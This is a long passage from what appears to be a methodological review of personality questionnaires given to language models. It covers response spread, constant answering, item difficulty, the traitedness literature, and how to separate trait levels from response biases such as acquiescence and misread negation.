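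On openness, both models scored 3.10 with a spread of 0.30, which fits answering 3, the midpoint, nine times out of ten and 4 the rest of the time. Their scores on agreeableness and conscientiousness were further from the midpoint, so they weren't giving the same answer throughout the questionnaire.

Li and colleagues credit these two models with "human-level stability" because of their low spreads. But the average person's spread on this questionnaire is 0.84 for extraversion and 0.82 for neuroticism, so a spread of zero is a different kind of response, not a human-level one. They instructed the models to reply only with a number from 1 to 5, where 3 meant "neither agree nor disagree". For a model inclined to say that the question doesn't apply to it, 3 was the closest available answer.

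Li and colleagues similarly call ChatGPT's pattern on a questionnaire about darker traits the most stable of the nine models. ChatGPT scored 3.00 on Machiavellianism with no spread, and its narcissism and psychopathy scores fit middle answers to all but about one item in eight or nine. These results may well be stable, but they are very weak evidence about whether ChatGPT is manipulative.

The models chose the middle option more often when Li and colleagues told them to have a trait. Five of the nine models, including GPT-4, gave the middle answer to every extraversion item when the prompt included the single added sentence "You are extraverted". GPT-4's extraversion score fell from 3.50 to 3.00 and its spread from 0.87 to zero. Judged by spread alone, GPT-4's extraversion became perfectly stable, but its answers no longer described it as extraverted.

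Llama3-8b's spread instead rose under stronger instructions. When Li and colleagues gave it a list of adjectives such as "outgoing" and "talkative", or a paragraph about an extraverted person, its extraversion score was 3.50 with a spread of 1.94. That is the largest spread possible at 3.50, and strong agreement with every item would produce exactly these figures on a scale with five positively keyed items in every eight. If so, Llama3-8b answered 3 to every item without the instructions and 5 to every item with them, and its spread went from the lowest possible value to almost the highest.

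### Five models with one answer for 300 items

Constant answering also occurs in more recent models. Meyer and colleagues found five models that each gave a single number as the answer to all 300 items. Three of them, from the Llama, Gemma and SmolLM families, have 3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) or fewer. The other two are a Ministral model with 8 billion and TildeOpen with 30 billion, so size alone doesn't prevent constant answering. Each item opened a fresh conversation, so the models couldn't have been copying their earlier answers.

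Meyer and colleagues don't state in their main text which number each model gave, and without it we can't tell how the models would do on Jiang and colleagues' criterion. Between 40% and 60% of the items for each trait in the 300-item questionnaire are positively keyed, so a model that answered every item with 1, or every item with 5, would have spreads between 1.96 and 2.00 and would clearly fail. A model that answered every item with 2, or every item with 4, would have spreads between 0.98 and 1.00, close to the human average. Its trait scores would all be between 2.8 and 3.2, so whether it passed would depend on how far from the midpoint a score has to be, and Jiang and colleagues set no exact distance.

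The five models may have been somewhat sensitive to the items. At temperature 0, a model gives the same answer to every item if it prefers that option each time, even if the wording makes that preference stronger or weaker.

People very rarely choose the same response throughout. NovoPsych (2023), a company that provides psychological tests, found and removed 181 people who had done so from a set of 410,376 answer sheets for Johnson's 120-item questionnaire. That is about one in 2,300, compared with one in eleven of Meyer and colleagues' models. Earlier screening may have removed others, so the true human rate could be higher, but probably not by enough to match the models' rate.

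This difference matters when choosing a questionnaire. Johnson left the keys unbalanced partly because there seemed to be little convincing evidence that response biases play an important role in measuring personality. That judgement was about people, who so rarely give the same answer to every item that the habit does little harm to scores on an unbalanced key. When a language model answers this way, an unbalanced key can make its fixed answer look like a trait.

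## Whether a stable trait must produce similar answers

Unlike a constant answerer, which ignores the items, a respondent may read every item, have the trait and answer truthfully. Jiang and colleagues assume that such a respondent's answers will be similar once the negatively keyed ones are reversed. Psychologists tested a closely related assumption on people decades earlier, with mostly disappointing results. The answers might also differ for simple reasons.

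### Items that demand more of the trait

"Feel comfortable around people" and "Am the life of the party" are both positively keyed extraversion items, but agreeing with the second takes a lot more extraversion. Someone fairly outgoing might agree with the first and disagree with the second, and give the same two answers every year.

Item response theory, a family of statistical models of how people answer tests, calls this property an item's difficulty. Let $\theta$ be the respondent's level of the trait, with the average person at 0, and let $b$ be the item's difficulty. In the simplest model, the chance of agreeing is

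$$P(\text{agree}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - b)}}.$$

A person whose level $\theta$ equals an item's difficulty $b$ has a 50% chance of agreeing with it. A person with a level of 1 agrees with an item of difficulty −1 about 88% of the time and with an item of difficulty 2 about 27% of the time, so the expected answers differ even though the person's level stays the same. The same is true of items on a five-point scale, which have four difficulties each, one for every step up the scale.

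The table shows three invented answer sheets for five positively keyed items, next to invented averages for the general population.

| Item | Average person | Steady extravert | Same answers, opposite order | Always 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feel comfortable around people | 4.0 | 5 | 2 | 4 |
| Make friends easily | 3.5 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Talk a lot | 3.0 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Love large parties | 2.5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
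| Am the life of the party | 2.0 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Trait score | 3.00 | 3.60 | 3.60 | 4.00 |
| Item spread | 0.71 | 1.02 | 1.02 | 0.00 |
| Spread after subtracting the average person's answers | 0.00 | 0.37 | 1.71 | 0.71 |

If the steady extravert gives exactly these answers every time, the trait is as stable as it could be. The item spread is still 1.02, about the same as the human average for extraversion, and none of it comes from the extravert changing answers.

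The next sheet has the same five numbers in the opposite order, so it has the same trait score and the same spread. It describes someone who is the life of the party but isn't comfortable around people, which is much harder to explain with a single level of extraversion. The item spread can't be used to tell the two sheets apart because it doesn't depend on which item got which answer.

Subtracting the average person's answer to each item before calculating the spread clearly separates the two sheets. The steady extravert's answers are all between 0 and 1 point above average, while the other sheet's run from 2 points below average to 3 above. The sheet with a 4 for every item has the lowest raw spread of the three, but after the subtraction its spread is larger than the steady extravert's, because its answers follow the expected pattern less closely.

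Psychologists have made a similar correction when measuring the spread of a person's answers. In *Moderators of Self-Other Agreement*, Biesanz, West and Graziano (1998) standardized every answer against the whole sample's answers to that item before calculating each person's spread. Jiang and colleagues used the raw spread. Researchers could make the correction for language models too, using the archived human answers to Johnson's 120-item questionnaire to calculate an average for each item.

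Even a statistic that allows for item difficulty may be too noisy for judging a single respondent. Reise and Waller, in *Traitedness and the Assessment of Response Pattern Scalability*, used item response theory to measure how well each of 1,000 people's answers fitted the expected pattern. Within the 11 scales they examined, this measure of fit had low split-half reliability, meaning a person's fit on half of a scale's items poorly predicted their fit on the other half.

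### Facets of a broad trait

Items also cover different parts of the trait. The six facets of Johnson's extraversion scale are friendliness, gregariousness, assertiveness, activity level, excitement-seeking and cheerfulness. A person can be high on some of these and low on others without contradiction.

A warm, cheerful person who enjoys company but hates taking charge and avoids thrills might have scored answers of 5 on every item for friendliness and cheerfulness, 4 for gregariousness, 3 for activity level, and 2 for assertiveness and excitement-seeking. The answers agree perfectly within each facet, but all 24 items together give a trait score of 3.50 and a spread of 1.26, which is well above the human average and within the range that random answers usually produce.

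These differences between facets help predict what people do. In two studies, Paunonen (1998), in *Hierarchical Organization of Personality and Prediction of Behavior*, found that adding narrower traits to the five broad ones improved predictions of behavior. A respondent whose facets differ may therefore have a real personality that a single extraversion score describes badly.

Checking whether answers agree more within facets than between them would be a better test than just calculating the spread within each facet. Each facet has only four items, and where these are all keyed the same way, a model that gives every item the same answer looks perfectly consistent. Jiang and colleagues' main results table gives figures only for the broad traits, so it can't show whether GPT-3.5's large spreads came from differences between facets or from contradictory answers within a facet.

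People's behavior also varies with the situation, and that variation can be stable. *Situation-Behavior Profiles as a Locus of Consistency in Personality*, a review, describes people as having lasting patterns in how they act in different situations as well as lasting average levels of behavior. Someone might be talkative with friends and silent in meetings for years. Many questionnaire items mention a particular setting, such as a party or a crowd, so this stable pattern would lead them to answer different items differently.

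### How the limit on spread affects comparisons

As shown earlier, the item spread can't exceed $\sqrt{(5 - T)(T - 1)}$ at a trait score of $T$. If the score is at least 4.72 or at most 1.28, even the largest possible spread is below the human average of 1.03 for extraversion.

One way to allow for this is to divide each spread by the largest one possible at that trait score. The table shows the resulting percentages for the three instruction-trained models that Jiang and colleagues tested. The human column is calculated from the average score and average spread, so it only approximates the average of individual people's percentages.

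| Spread as a share of its maximum | T0++ | Alpaca | GPT-3.5 | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | 55% | 56% | 91% | 54% |
| Conscientiousness | 31% | 52% | 84% | 52% |
| Extraversion | 58% | 58% | 88% | 53% |
| Agreeableness | 70% | 45% | 64% | 54% |
| Neuroticism | 52% | 44% | 85% | 52% |
| Mean | 53% | 51% | 80%+ | 53% |

GPT-3.5's spread averages 82% of the maximum, so its answers still look scattered after the correction. The correction changes the result for T0++ most. Its average raw spread is 0.84, compared with 1.03 for people, so it appears clearly more consistent, but the two are level as a share of the maximum. On neuroticism, T0++'s raw spread is 0.30 below the human figure, but its very low trait score accounts for the whole gap.

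Agreeableness shows the opposite pattern. T0++'s raw spread of 1.01 is almost identical to the human 1.02, but its trait score of 4.39 allows less variation, and its spread is 70% of the maximum possible at that score. A few of its answers must have been far from the rest. Alpaca's results hardly change, because its trait scores are mostly close to people's.

Dividing by the maximum doesn't correct for item difficulty or facets, but it shows that two models may differ in raw spread only because their trait scores differ.

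### Low spread and human-like spread

Jiang and colleagues don't make clear how large a model's spread should be. They call for a low spread in their footnote on the midpoint condition, but in the main text they call for one that matches the average person's.

If a model's scored answers are all 4 on a scale with both positively and negatively keyed items, its trait score is 4.00 and its spread is zero. According to the footnote, this model has an evident personality, but according to the main text it doesn't, because its spread is a full point below the human average.

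Neither verdict is quite right. To get this result, the model must have answered "Moderately Accurate" to every positively keyed item and "Moderately Inaccurate" to every negatively keyed one. It therefore distinguished items that described one end of the trait from items that described the other, which it could not have done by giving the same answer every time. But it also rated feeling comfortable around people and being the life of the party as equally true of itself, which real people seldom do.

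T0++ came close to this on conscientiousness, with a trait score of 4.33 and a spread of 0.47. That is the smallest spread possible at that score, and it can occur only if every scored answer was a 4 or a 5. The footnote would make this the clearest case of a personality in the whole table, while the main text would count it as a miss by half a point. (On the longer questionnaire, as noted earlier, the spread was ordinary.)

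The version that requires a human-like spread also handles strong traits poorly. Jiang and colleagues say that a score of 1 or 5 indicates a strong tendency, but a respondent can score exactly 5 only if every answer scores 5, which makes the spread zero. The most extraverted respondent possible would therefore fail, because its answers would vary less than people's do.

Matching people is the easier of the two versions to defend, because people answered the same items and the spread in their answers already includes the effects of item difficulty and facets. But that spread also includes the effects of carelessness and response bias, which a model shouldn't have to reproduce to count as having a trait.

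### Research on whether everyone has every trait

In 1974 the psychologists Daryl Bem and Andrea Allen suggested that a trait might not apply to everyone. Studies at the time found only weak correlations between people's trait scores and their behavior. Bem and Allen thought this might be because researchers were mixing people whose friendliness, for example, guides their behavior with people whose friendliness depends on the occasion. Psychologists later called the degree to which a trait applies to a person "traitedness".

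Bem and Allen divided people into a consistent group and a variable group, then compared their descriptions of themselves with ratings by parents and friends and with observed behavior. Krahe's *Personality and Social Psychology* reports that the measures of friendliness correlated at 0.57 in the consistent group and 0.27 in the variable group. For conscientiousness, the correlations were 0.36 and 0.12.

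Accounts differ on how Bem and Allen formed the groups. Krahe says they used people's own ratings of how much they varied. Biesanz and colleagues report that for conscientiousness, Bem and Allen used how much a person's answers varied across the conscientiousness items, relative to the variance of that person's answers on other scales. If so, they used a version of Jiang and colleagues' criterion almost half a century earlier.

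Roy Baumeister and Dianne Tice developed the idea in 1988. They proposed that each trait comes with a "metatrait", the trait of having or not having that trait. They measured it by the variance in a person's answers across items, without dividing by the variance on other scales. On this view, two people can both score 3.5 on extraversion, but the score can describe a real tendency in one and very little in the other. Jiang and colleagues have a similar question about whether a language model's score describes a real tendency.

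Later studies gave mixed results. William Chaplin and Lewis Goldberg's attempted replication, published in the mid-1980s, is usually cited as a failure, and Krahe lists it among the studies that found no link between self-rated and actual consistency, though Biesanz and colleagues count it among three studies that supported the relative variance measure for conscientiousness. A 1986 study by Hofstee and Smid found no support for ordinary inter-item variability on any of 14 traits.

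Auke Tellegen and other critics also objected to the measures themselves. Dividing by the variance on other scales makes a person's result for conscientiousness depend on which other traits the researcher included. Using the raw variance avoids this, but the item difficulty problem recurs, because some situations bring out a behavior in almost everyone and others in almost no one.

Biesanz and colleagues ran one of the more direct tests in two studies, with 102 and 148 students in the main analyses. Students rated themselves three times, at least a week apart, on 19 adjectives for conscientiousness and 20 for extraversion. Two or three people who knew each student, such as friends or a parent, rated the student on the same adjectives. If a low spread shows that someone really has a trait, the self-ratings of students with low spreads should have agreed better with other people's ratings of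 them.

In the two studies combined, the spread of a student's answers had no statistically significant effect on agreement. The effect was 0.07 for conscientiousness and 0.06 for extraversion, on a scale where 0 means no effect. In the first study, agreement was slightly better for students whose answers varied more, the opposite of the predicted direction.

Repeating a similar pattern of high and low answers from one week to the next did help, with modest but significant effects of 0.19 and 0.18. Students with more stable patterns also tended to have larger spreads, with correlations between 0.47 and 0.59. This is partly arithmetic, because someone who gives nearly the same answer to every adjective has hardly any pattern to repeat. The advantage of stable patterns remained when Biesanz and colleagues adjusted for spread.

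In 1937, Gordon Allport responded to a study which had found that children who were honest in one situation were often dishonest in another. He argued that this showed only that children weren't all consistent in the same way, "not that they are inconsistent with themselves". Biesanz and colleagues extended this point to questionnaires, concluding that a single answer sheet doesn't contain enough information to tell whether a person is consistent with themselves.

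However, a person's spread is more than noise. *Revisiting the stability of variability*, a study of university students, measured traitedness by the standard deviation of each student's answers on each Big Five trait. Students differed reliably in how stable these standard deviations were over time, and the standard deviations for the five traits were positively correlated. Biesanz and colleagues also found weak correlations, 0.24 and 0.23, between spreads on conscientiousness and extraversion. A large spread on one trait may therefore partly reflect how someone answers questionnaires in general, and be weaker evidence of whether that person has the trait.

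### What a stable trait does predict

Defenders of the criterion can reasonably reply that the human research compared people with each other, and that nearly all of them had presumably read the items and had some amount of each trait. Small differences in spread among such people might mean little, even if a very large spread still showed that something was wrong. The student study by Marjanovic and colleagues supports this, since spread separated real answers from random ones quite well. A language model's spread could be much further from the typical human range than that of any student in these studies.

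This reply works better for high spreads than for low ones. If a model's answers about extraversion are as scattered as random numbers, a single level of extraversion probably didn't produce them, although an uneven set of facets might have. A low or human-like spread is much weaker evidence that a single level did produce the answers. In the human studies, people with lower spreads weren't reliably easier for others to describe, and rearranging the steady extravert's answers into an order that made little sense didn't change their spread.

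A stable trait should make a respondent's answers differ from the average person's in the same direction, at least within a facet. An outgoing respondent should still agree more readily with items that most people agree with than with items that few do, but should score above average on most items of both kinds. The pattern of answers should also be similar when the respondent retakes the questionnaire. For a language model, the retest has to change something, such as the wording or order of the items, because at temperature 0 an identical prompt will produce much the same answers whether or not the model has a stable trait.

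## Separating a trait from a response bias

Many respondents probably have both a trait and a response bias. A model could describe itself as outgoing and also lean towards the upper end of the scale whatever the item. Meyer and colleagues separate the two by splitting each answer into a part that depends on the trait, a part that is the same for every item, and a remainder.

### Estimating the trait and the bias

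On a five-point scale, their model for a respondent's raw answer to item $j$ is

$$x_j = 3 + k_j(\theta - 3) + b + \varepsilon_j.$$

The 3 is the midpoint of the scale. The trait level $\theta$ now runs from 1 to 5, like the answers. The key $k_j$ is $+1$ for a positively keyed item and $-1$ for a negatively keyed one. The response bias $b$ is not multiplied by the key, so it raises every answer when it is positive and lowers every answer when it is negative. The noise term $\varepsilon_j$ covers whatever is left over.

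A respondent with a trait level of 4 and a bias of 0.5 would, apart from noise, answer 4.5 to "Make friends easily" and 2.5 to "Avoid crowds". The trait moves the two answers in opposite directions, while the bias raises both.

Let $P$ be the mean raw answer to the positively keyed items and $N$ the mean raw answer to the negatively keyed ones. If the noise averages out, $P = \theta + b$ and $N = 6 - \theta + b$. Subtracting one from the other cancels the bias, and adding them cancels the trait, which gives the two estimates

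$$\hat\theta = 3 + \frac{P - N}{2}, \qquad \hat b = \frac{P + N}{2} - 3.$$

Here are four invented respondents answering the four extraversion items from the first worked example.

| | Key | Outgoing | Always 4 | Outgoing and biased | Outgoing and erratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make friends easily | + | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Feel comfortable around people | + | 4 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Prefer to be alone | − | 2 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
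| Avoid crowds | − | 2 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| $P$ | | 4 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| $N$ | | 2 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Estimated trait | | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Estimated bias | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Trait score | | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Item spread | | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The bias estimate can distinguish the last two respondents, but Jiang and colleagues' two statistics can't, because both respondents have the same trait score and item spread.

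Four items are far too few for real use. On a balanced scale of $n$ items, both estimates have a standard error of roughly the standard deviation of the noise divided by $\sqrt{n}$. If the noise has a standard deviation of 1, the standard error is 0.5 with four items, 0.20 with 24 and 0.13 with 60.

The trait score equals the estimated trait $\hat\theta$ only when the scale is balanced, with equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items. Otherwise the trait score is $\hat\theta + (2p - 1)\hat b$, where $\hat b$ is the estimated response bias and $p$ is the share of positively keyed items. On Johnson's extraversion scale, $p$ is 0.75, so the trait score includes half of the estimated bias.

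Item difficulty also affects the bias estimate. If the negatively keyed items on a scale are hard for anyone to agree with, everyone's estimated bias will be a little too low. Respondents can still be compared with each other, because the error is the same for all of them, but a single model's bias is best compared with the human average on the same items.

### What the item spread contains

After reverse scoring, the answer to a positively keyed item is $\theta + b + \varepsilon_j$, and the answer to a negatively keyed one is $\theta - b - \varepsilon_j$. The bias therefore splits the scored answers into two groups that lie $2b$ apart. As with the constant answerer, two values that far apart in shares $p$ and $1 - p$ have a variance of $4p(1-p)b^2$. The noise adds its own variance, so if the items are equally difficult,

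$$\sigma^2 \approx 4p(1-p)\,b^2 + \sigma_\varepsilon^2.$$

Differences in difficulty would add a third term. The trait level doesn't appear in the formula, but it limits the spread near the ends of the scale.

A given spread can come from either response bias or noise. The average person's spread on Johnson's openness scale, which is balanced, is 1.06. A respondent with no bias and noise of 1.06 would have that spread, as would a respondent with a bias of 1 and noise of only 0.35. The second respondent is close to answering "Moderately Accurate" to every item.

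A low spread does limit the size of the bias. On a balanced scale, the estimated bias can't be larger than the spread, because the bias term alone would then exceed the total. T0++ had a spread of 0.47 on conscientiousness, where the keys are almost balanced, so its bias there was at most about 0.47. This is a point in favor of the version of Jiang and colleagues' criterion that requires a low spread. The version that requires a human-like spread protects much less against bias, since a spread of 1 allows a bias of 1.

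When all the items are keyed in the same direction, the trait score includes all of the response bias, and no calculation on those answers can separate the two. Meyer and colleagues suggest reversing the order of the response labels on half the items, which might separate them without new items, but they had not tried it.

### Agree bias in three models

The first large comparison with people used almost the same statistic. In *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models*, Sühr, Samadi and colleagues (2023) gave a 50-item Big Five test from the IPIP to GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, and compared the answers with those of 1,015,342 people who had taken the test online. After reverse-scoring, they subtracted the mean for the negatively keyed items from the mean for the positively keyed ones. They call the result agree bias, which in the notation above is $(\theta +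 b) - (\theta - b)$, or $2b$.

People's agree bias averaged close to zero. GPT-4's was 0.6, higher than that of 89% of people, which is suggestive but not statistically significant. GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 both had a bias of 1.5, which fewer than about one person in 200 would reach. These figures correspond to a $b$ of 0.3 for GPT-4 and 0.75 for the other two.

In the measurement model, a respondent contradicts itself, agreeing on average with both kinds of item, whenever $b$ is larger than the distance between its trait level and the midpoint. A bias of 0.75 causes this at any trait level between 2.25 and 3.75, a range that includes a great many people. *Do Personality Tests Generalize to Large Language Models?*, a workshop version of the same study, reports that the models often agreed both with items like "I am introverted" and with items like "I am extraverted".

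Sühr and colleagues pooled the items of all five traits, which makes GPT-4's agree bias harder to interpret. In the IPIP's key for this test, 7 of the 10 openness items are positively keyed, but only 2 of the 10 items for emotional stability (the opposite of neuroticism) are. An unbiased respondent that scored 4.5 on openness, agreeableness and conscientiousness and 3.5 on the other two traits would have an agree bias of 0.27 solely because the balance of positively and negatively keyed items differs between traits. That is almost half of GPT-4's figure, though small compared with 1.5. Calculating the bias separately for each trait avoids the problem. Sühr and colleagues also counted invalid answers as 3s, which would tend to pull a model's agree bias towards zero.

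Suppose, for illustration, that GPT-3.5 had the same bias of 0.75 when Jiang and colleagues tested it, though they may have used a different version. Correcting for the bias would lower its extraversion score from 4.00 to about 3.6 and raise its agreeableness score from 3.58 to about 3.9. A model that looked notably outgoing and slightly less agreeable than average would turn out to be only slightly more outgoing and somewhat more agreeable than average. But the bias would account for less than a fifth of the variance in GPT-3.5's openness answers, so most of that variance must have come from something else.

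### Comparing 56 models with 20,993 people

Meyer and colleagues applied the measurement model to 56 language models at once, counting each as one respondent. They used the 300-item version of Johnson's questionnaire, which has nearly equal numbers of positively and negatively keyed items.

For each trait, they correlated $P$ with $N$ across respondents. If respondents differ mainly in the trait, those with a high $P$ will have a low $N$, and the correlation will be negative. If they differ mainly in bias, a high $P$ will go with a high $N$, and the correlation will be positive. Formally, with $\sigma_\theta^2$ and $\sigma_b^2$ for the variances of trait and bias across respondents, and assuming that the two are independent, the covariance of $P$ and $N$ is $\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2$. With many items the noise hardly matters, and the correlation is

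$$\rho = \frac{\sigma_b^2 - \sigma_\theta^2}{\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\theta^2}.$$

Rearranging gives the share of the differences between respondents that comes from bias:

$$\pi_b = \frac{\sigma_b^2}{\sigma_\theta^2 + \sigma_b^2} = \frac{1 + \rho}{2}.$$

The last column of the table leaves out the five constant answerers.

| Trait | 20,993 people | 56 models | 51 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openness | −0.73 | +0.73 | +0.63 |
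| Conscientiousness | −0.74 | +0.64 | +0.57 |
| Extraversion | −0.75 | +0.81 | +0.74 |
| Agreeableness | −0.69 | +0.61 | +0.55 |
| Neuroticism | −0.82 | +0.68 | +0.59 |

People who agree that they worry about things tend to deny that they keep their cool, but the models that agree more with the first kind of statement also tend to agree more with the second.

Bias accounts for 9–16% of the variance between people and 81–90% of the variance between models. With the constant answerers excluded, the correlations still imply a bias share of roughly 78–87% among models, so the constant answerers don't explain the gap. Any noise left in the averages would pull both groups' shares towards 50%, so the true gap is probably slightly wider than reported.

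Larger models weren't much less biased. Among the 46 downloadable models, which had between 1 billion and 70 billion parameters, the correlation between the size of the bias and the logarithm of the parameter count ranged from −0.14 to −0.25 across traits. None of these correlations was statistically significant.

The ten proprietary models, which included versions of Claude, GPT-5.4, Gemini, Qwen and Grok, showed significantly less bias than the downloadable models on agreeableness and neuroticism. Their bias was about the same as the median person's on agreeableness and conscientiousness, and about twice as large on openness and extraversion. The correlation between $P$ and $N$ across these models was still positive but weaker, and ten models are too few to estimate it reliably.

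Meyer and colleagues add that both groups of models are consistently more biased than "the average human". This comparison is somewhat unfair because they calculated the average human from the answers of thousands of people. Averaging removes noise, but it also cancels out real biases in opposite directions, so the average human is less biased than most actual people. Comparing a model with the range of individual people is more informative. On some traits, the proprietary models are within or near the ordinary human range.

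### Whether a high bias share means that models have no traits

The bias share measures how much of the difference between respondents comes from response bias. It doesn't measure how much of any one model's answers comes from bias, and it can be high even if every model has a strong trait.

Suppose a group of models have agreeableness levels close to 4.2, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between models, and biases with a standard deviation of 0.4. The bias share is $0.16 / (0.04 + 0.16)$, or 80%, even though every model is clearly agreeable. If the standard deviation of agreeableness were 0.6, the same biases would give a share of only 31%. Models that companies have all trained to be pleasant could well resemble the first case.

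Some evidence suggests that models do have similar trait levels. Zierahn, Cachero and colleagues (2026), in *Personality Without Persons?*, gave a Big Five questionnaire to 244 models from 49 families. Differences between models made up only 3% of the total variance in scores. They also compared models before and after the training that turns them into assistants, and found that it systematically moved scores towards socially desirable traits. If most developers push their models in the same direction, the trait variance between models will shrink and the share due to response bias will rise.

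But Meyer and colleagues also estimated each model's trait levels, and the estimates cluster near the midpoint of the scale on all five traits. If the models were uniformly kind and calm, the estimates would cluster near the desirable ends instead. So the most obvious defense of the claim that the models have traits, that the traits are strong but shared, seems to be wrong for this group of models and this way of asking.

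The clustering is still weaker evidence against traits than it first appears, because the limits of the scale produce part of it. Since $P$ and $N$ both have to lie between 1 and 5, the distance of the estimated trait from the midpoint and the size of the estimated bias can't add up to more than 2. A model with a bias of 1.5 must have an estimated trait between 2.5 and 3.5, whatever its trait would have been without the bias. The limit doesn't explain why models with small biases also score near the middle.

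A trait level near the midpoint is also ordinary for a person, so a model with an estimated extraversion of 3.3 and hardly any bias may be answering at random or accurately describing a moderately outgoing character. The estimates of trait level and bias can't distinguish these cases, but checking whether the model agrees more readily with the easy items than with the hard ones could.

The clustering may also depend on asking one item at a time. Salecha, Ireland and colleagues gave several models a 100-item Big Five questionnaire in batches of different sizes, starting a new conversation for each batch (*Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses*, 2024). These are GPT-4's trait scores.

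| Trait | One item per prompt | Twenty items per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | 3.31 | 4.09 |
| Conscientiousness | 3.25 | 4.20 |
| Extraversion | 3.00 | 3.74 |
| Agreeableness | 3.64 | 4.41 |
| Neuroticism | 2.87 | 2.02 |

When GPT-4 was given one item at a time, it scored close to the midpoint on most traits. When it was given twenty at once, it looked much more like the kind, calm assistant people might expect. Meyer and colleagues' bias shares come from single items in fresh conversations, so they describe the condition in which GPT-4's scores were least distinctive. But the batch scores aren't necessarily the true ones. GPT-4 could usually recognize that a handful of the items came from a personality test, and telling it so moved its scores in the desirable direction even when it saw only one item. The format seems to affect the estimated trait a good deal, which is a problem for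 the view that either format reveals a lasting tendency.

The noise term, $\varepsilon_j$, could also contain a disposition. It includes anything a model does on one item and not on others, and at temperature 0 it isn't random like a coin toss. If a model reliably rated itself as loving parties and hating small talk, much of that pattern would count as noise.

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, separated such patterns from real randomness by asking for the same rating several times. Ten models rated more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how exciting or how moral each word is, producing 74.9 million ratings. Kriegmair and Wulff split the variance into four parts: what the models agreed on, each model's overall lean towards high or low ratings, each model's distinctive reactions to particular words, and noise. The distinctive reactions made up 16.9% of the variance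 on average, ranging from 4.8% for how pleasant a word is to 34.0% for its association with men or women. A model's distinctive reactions on one scale were also easier to predict from its own ratings on the other scales than from other models' ratings.

A distinctive rating of the word "thunder" is not a personality trait, but these word ratings show that models can lean towards one end of the scale and still have stable differences in how they respond to content. The Big Five items may be poor at detecting such differences. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* supports this to some extent. Its items about habits such as hedging or refusing requests, about half of them negatively keyed, revealed five repeatable dimensions on which models' self-descriptions differ.

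Meyer and colleagues caution against concluding that language models have no dispositions. Their evidence strongly supports a narrower claim that when two models in their study differ in how they answer Big Five items presented one at a time, the difference is mostly in how they use the scale. This is a serious problem for anyone ranking models by extraversion, but it doesn't settle whether a particular model has a trait.

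### Misread negation

Separating a trait from a response bias depends on the language model understanding whether agreeing with an item indicates more or less of the trait. Many negatively keyed items contain a word like "not", which language models have often mishandled. If a language model overlooks the "not", the measurement model will count its trait as a response bias.

Suppose an outgoing model, with a trait level of 4 and no bias, reads "I do not enjoy parties" as if the "not" were missing. It then answers 4 instead of 2. If it does this on every negatively keyed item, $P$ and $N$ are both 4, so the estimated trait is 3 and the estimated bias is 1. A respondent that always answers 4 would get the same estimates. A shy model with a trait level of 2 would get an estimated bias of −1. Across a group of such models, $P$ and $N$ would be perfectly correlated, and the bias share would be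 100% even though the models had no bias and differed only in the trait. Misread negation could therefore produce everything in Meyer and colleagues' main table.

In *You don't need a personality test to know these models are unreliable*, Shu, Zhang and colleagues (2023) asked models to answer yes or no to 693 statements from 39 questionnaires, then reversed the meaning of the statements and asked again. A model's negation consistency is the share of statements on which its answer flipped, as it should have. Random answers would score about 50%, and a model that always said yes would score zero.

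Ten of the 15 models scored close to 50% or lower. The five that did better included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two of the larger models in Google's Flan-T5 family. Many models of that period could therefore plausibly have failed to account for reversed meaning.

Shu and colleagues reversed the statements in two ways, by inserting a negation word and by rephrasing without one. Every model was less consistent on the rephrased statements than on the negated ones, which suggests that the word "not" wasn't the models' only difficulty. Some of this inconsistency may be reasonable, because a rephrased statement is often a stronger claim than a plain denial. Someone who is indifferent to large parties should say yes to "I do not love large parties", but can say no to both "I love large parties" and "I hate large parties" without contradiction.

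Meyer and colleagues tested the negation explanation by leaving out the negatively keyed items that contain a negation and recalculating the correlations. If overlooked negations had been the cause, the correlations should have turned negative, as they are in people. They changed by only −0.03 to +0.08, which is good evidence that words like "not" aren't responsible.

This check doesn't rule out a broader version of the explanation, in which a model might respond to the topic of an item but miss its direction, so that "Avoid crowds" gets whatever answer the model would give about crowds. In that case, a model that was outgoing and calm would give high answers to items about company and low answers to items about worry, whichever way they pointed. Its estimated bias would then be positive on extraversion and negative on neuroticism. A plain response bias towards one end of the response scale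 should instead have the same sign on every trait. Meyer and colleagues found that a model's bias was fairly stable in direction and size from scale to scale, especially within the same questionnaire, which fits a plain response bias better.

Answer biases also appear on questions without negation. Hasan, Greff and Grissom (2026), in *Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators*, asked 29 models questions about likelihood, such as whether someone who will probably be at a party might be there. They scored each model by its lower accuracy on two sets of questions, those where the right answer was yes and those where it was no, so a model that always gave the same answer would score zero. Only 9 of the 29 models beat chance. Most had a fixed preference for "yes" or "no", whether or not the question contained a negation. The wording of a negation also changed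 accuracy by up to 64 percentage points between questions with the same meaning, so negation seems to be a second source of error on top of the bias.

### Whether the bias is acquiescence

In people, the best-known response bias is acquiescence, the tendency to agree. One might expect the same of assistants, given their reputation for telling users what they want to hear. Sühr and colleagues suggested that acquiescence in their three models might come from training on human ratings, if the raters preferred answers that agreed with them.

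The later evidence mostly goes against acquiescence as a general explanation. Meyer and colleagues found biases in both directions, with some models leaning towards agreement and others towards disagreement. Hasan and colleagues likewise found that some models strongly preferred yes and others no. If models shared a tendency to agree, nearly all of them would have leaned that way. Sühr and colleagues found that all three models they tested leaned towards agreement, but three models from 2023 are a small sample.

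Braun (2025), in *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models*, tested directly for this tendency. Five models classified legal texts in English, German and Polish. The neutral prompt offered two labels, such as "Valid" and "Void". Other prompts asked whether the first label was right, whether the model agreed that it was, or whether the model disagreed. Acquiescent models should accept the first label more often when asked whether they agree with it.

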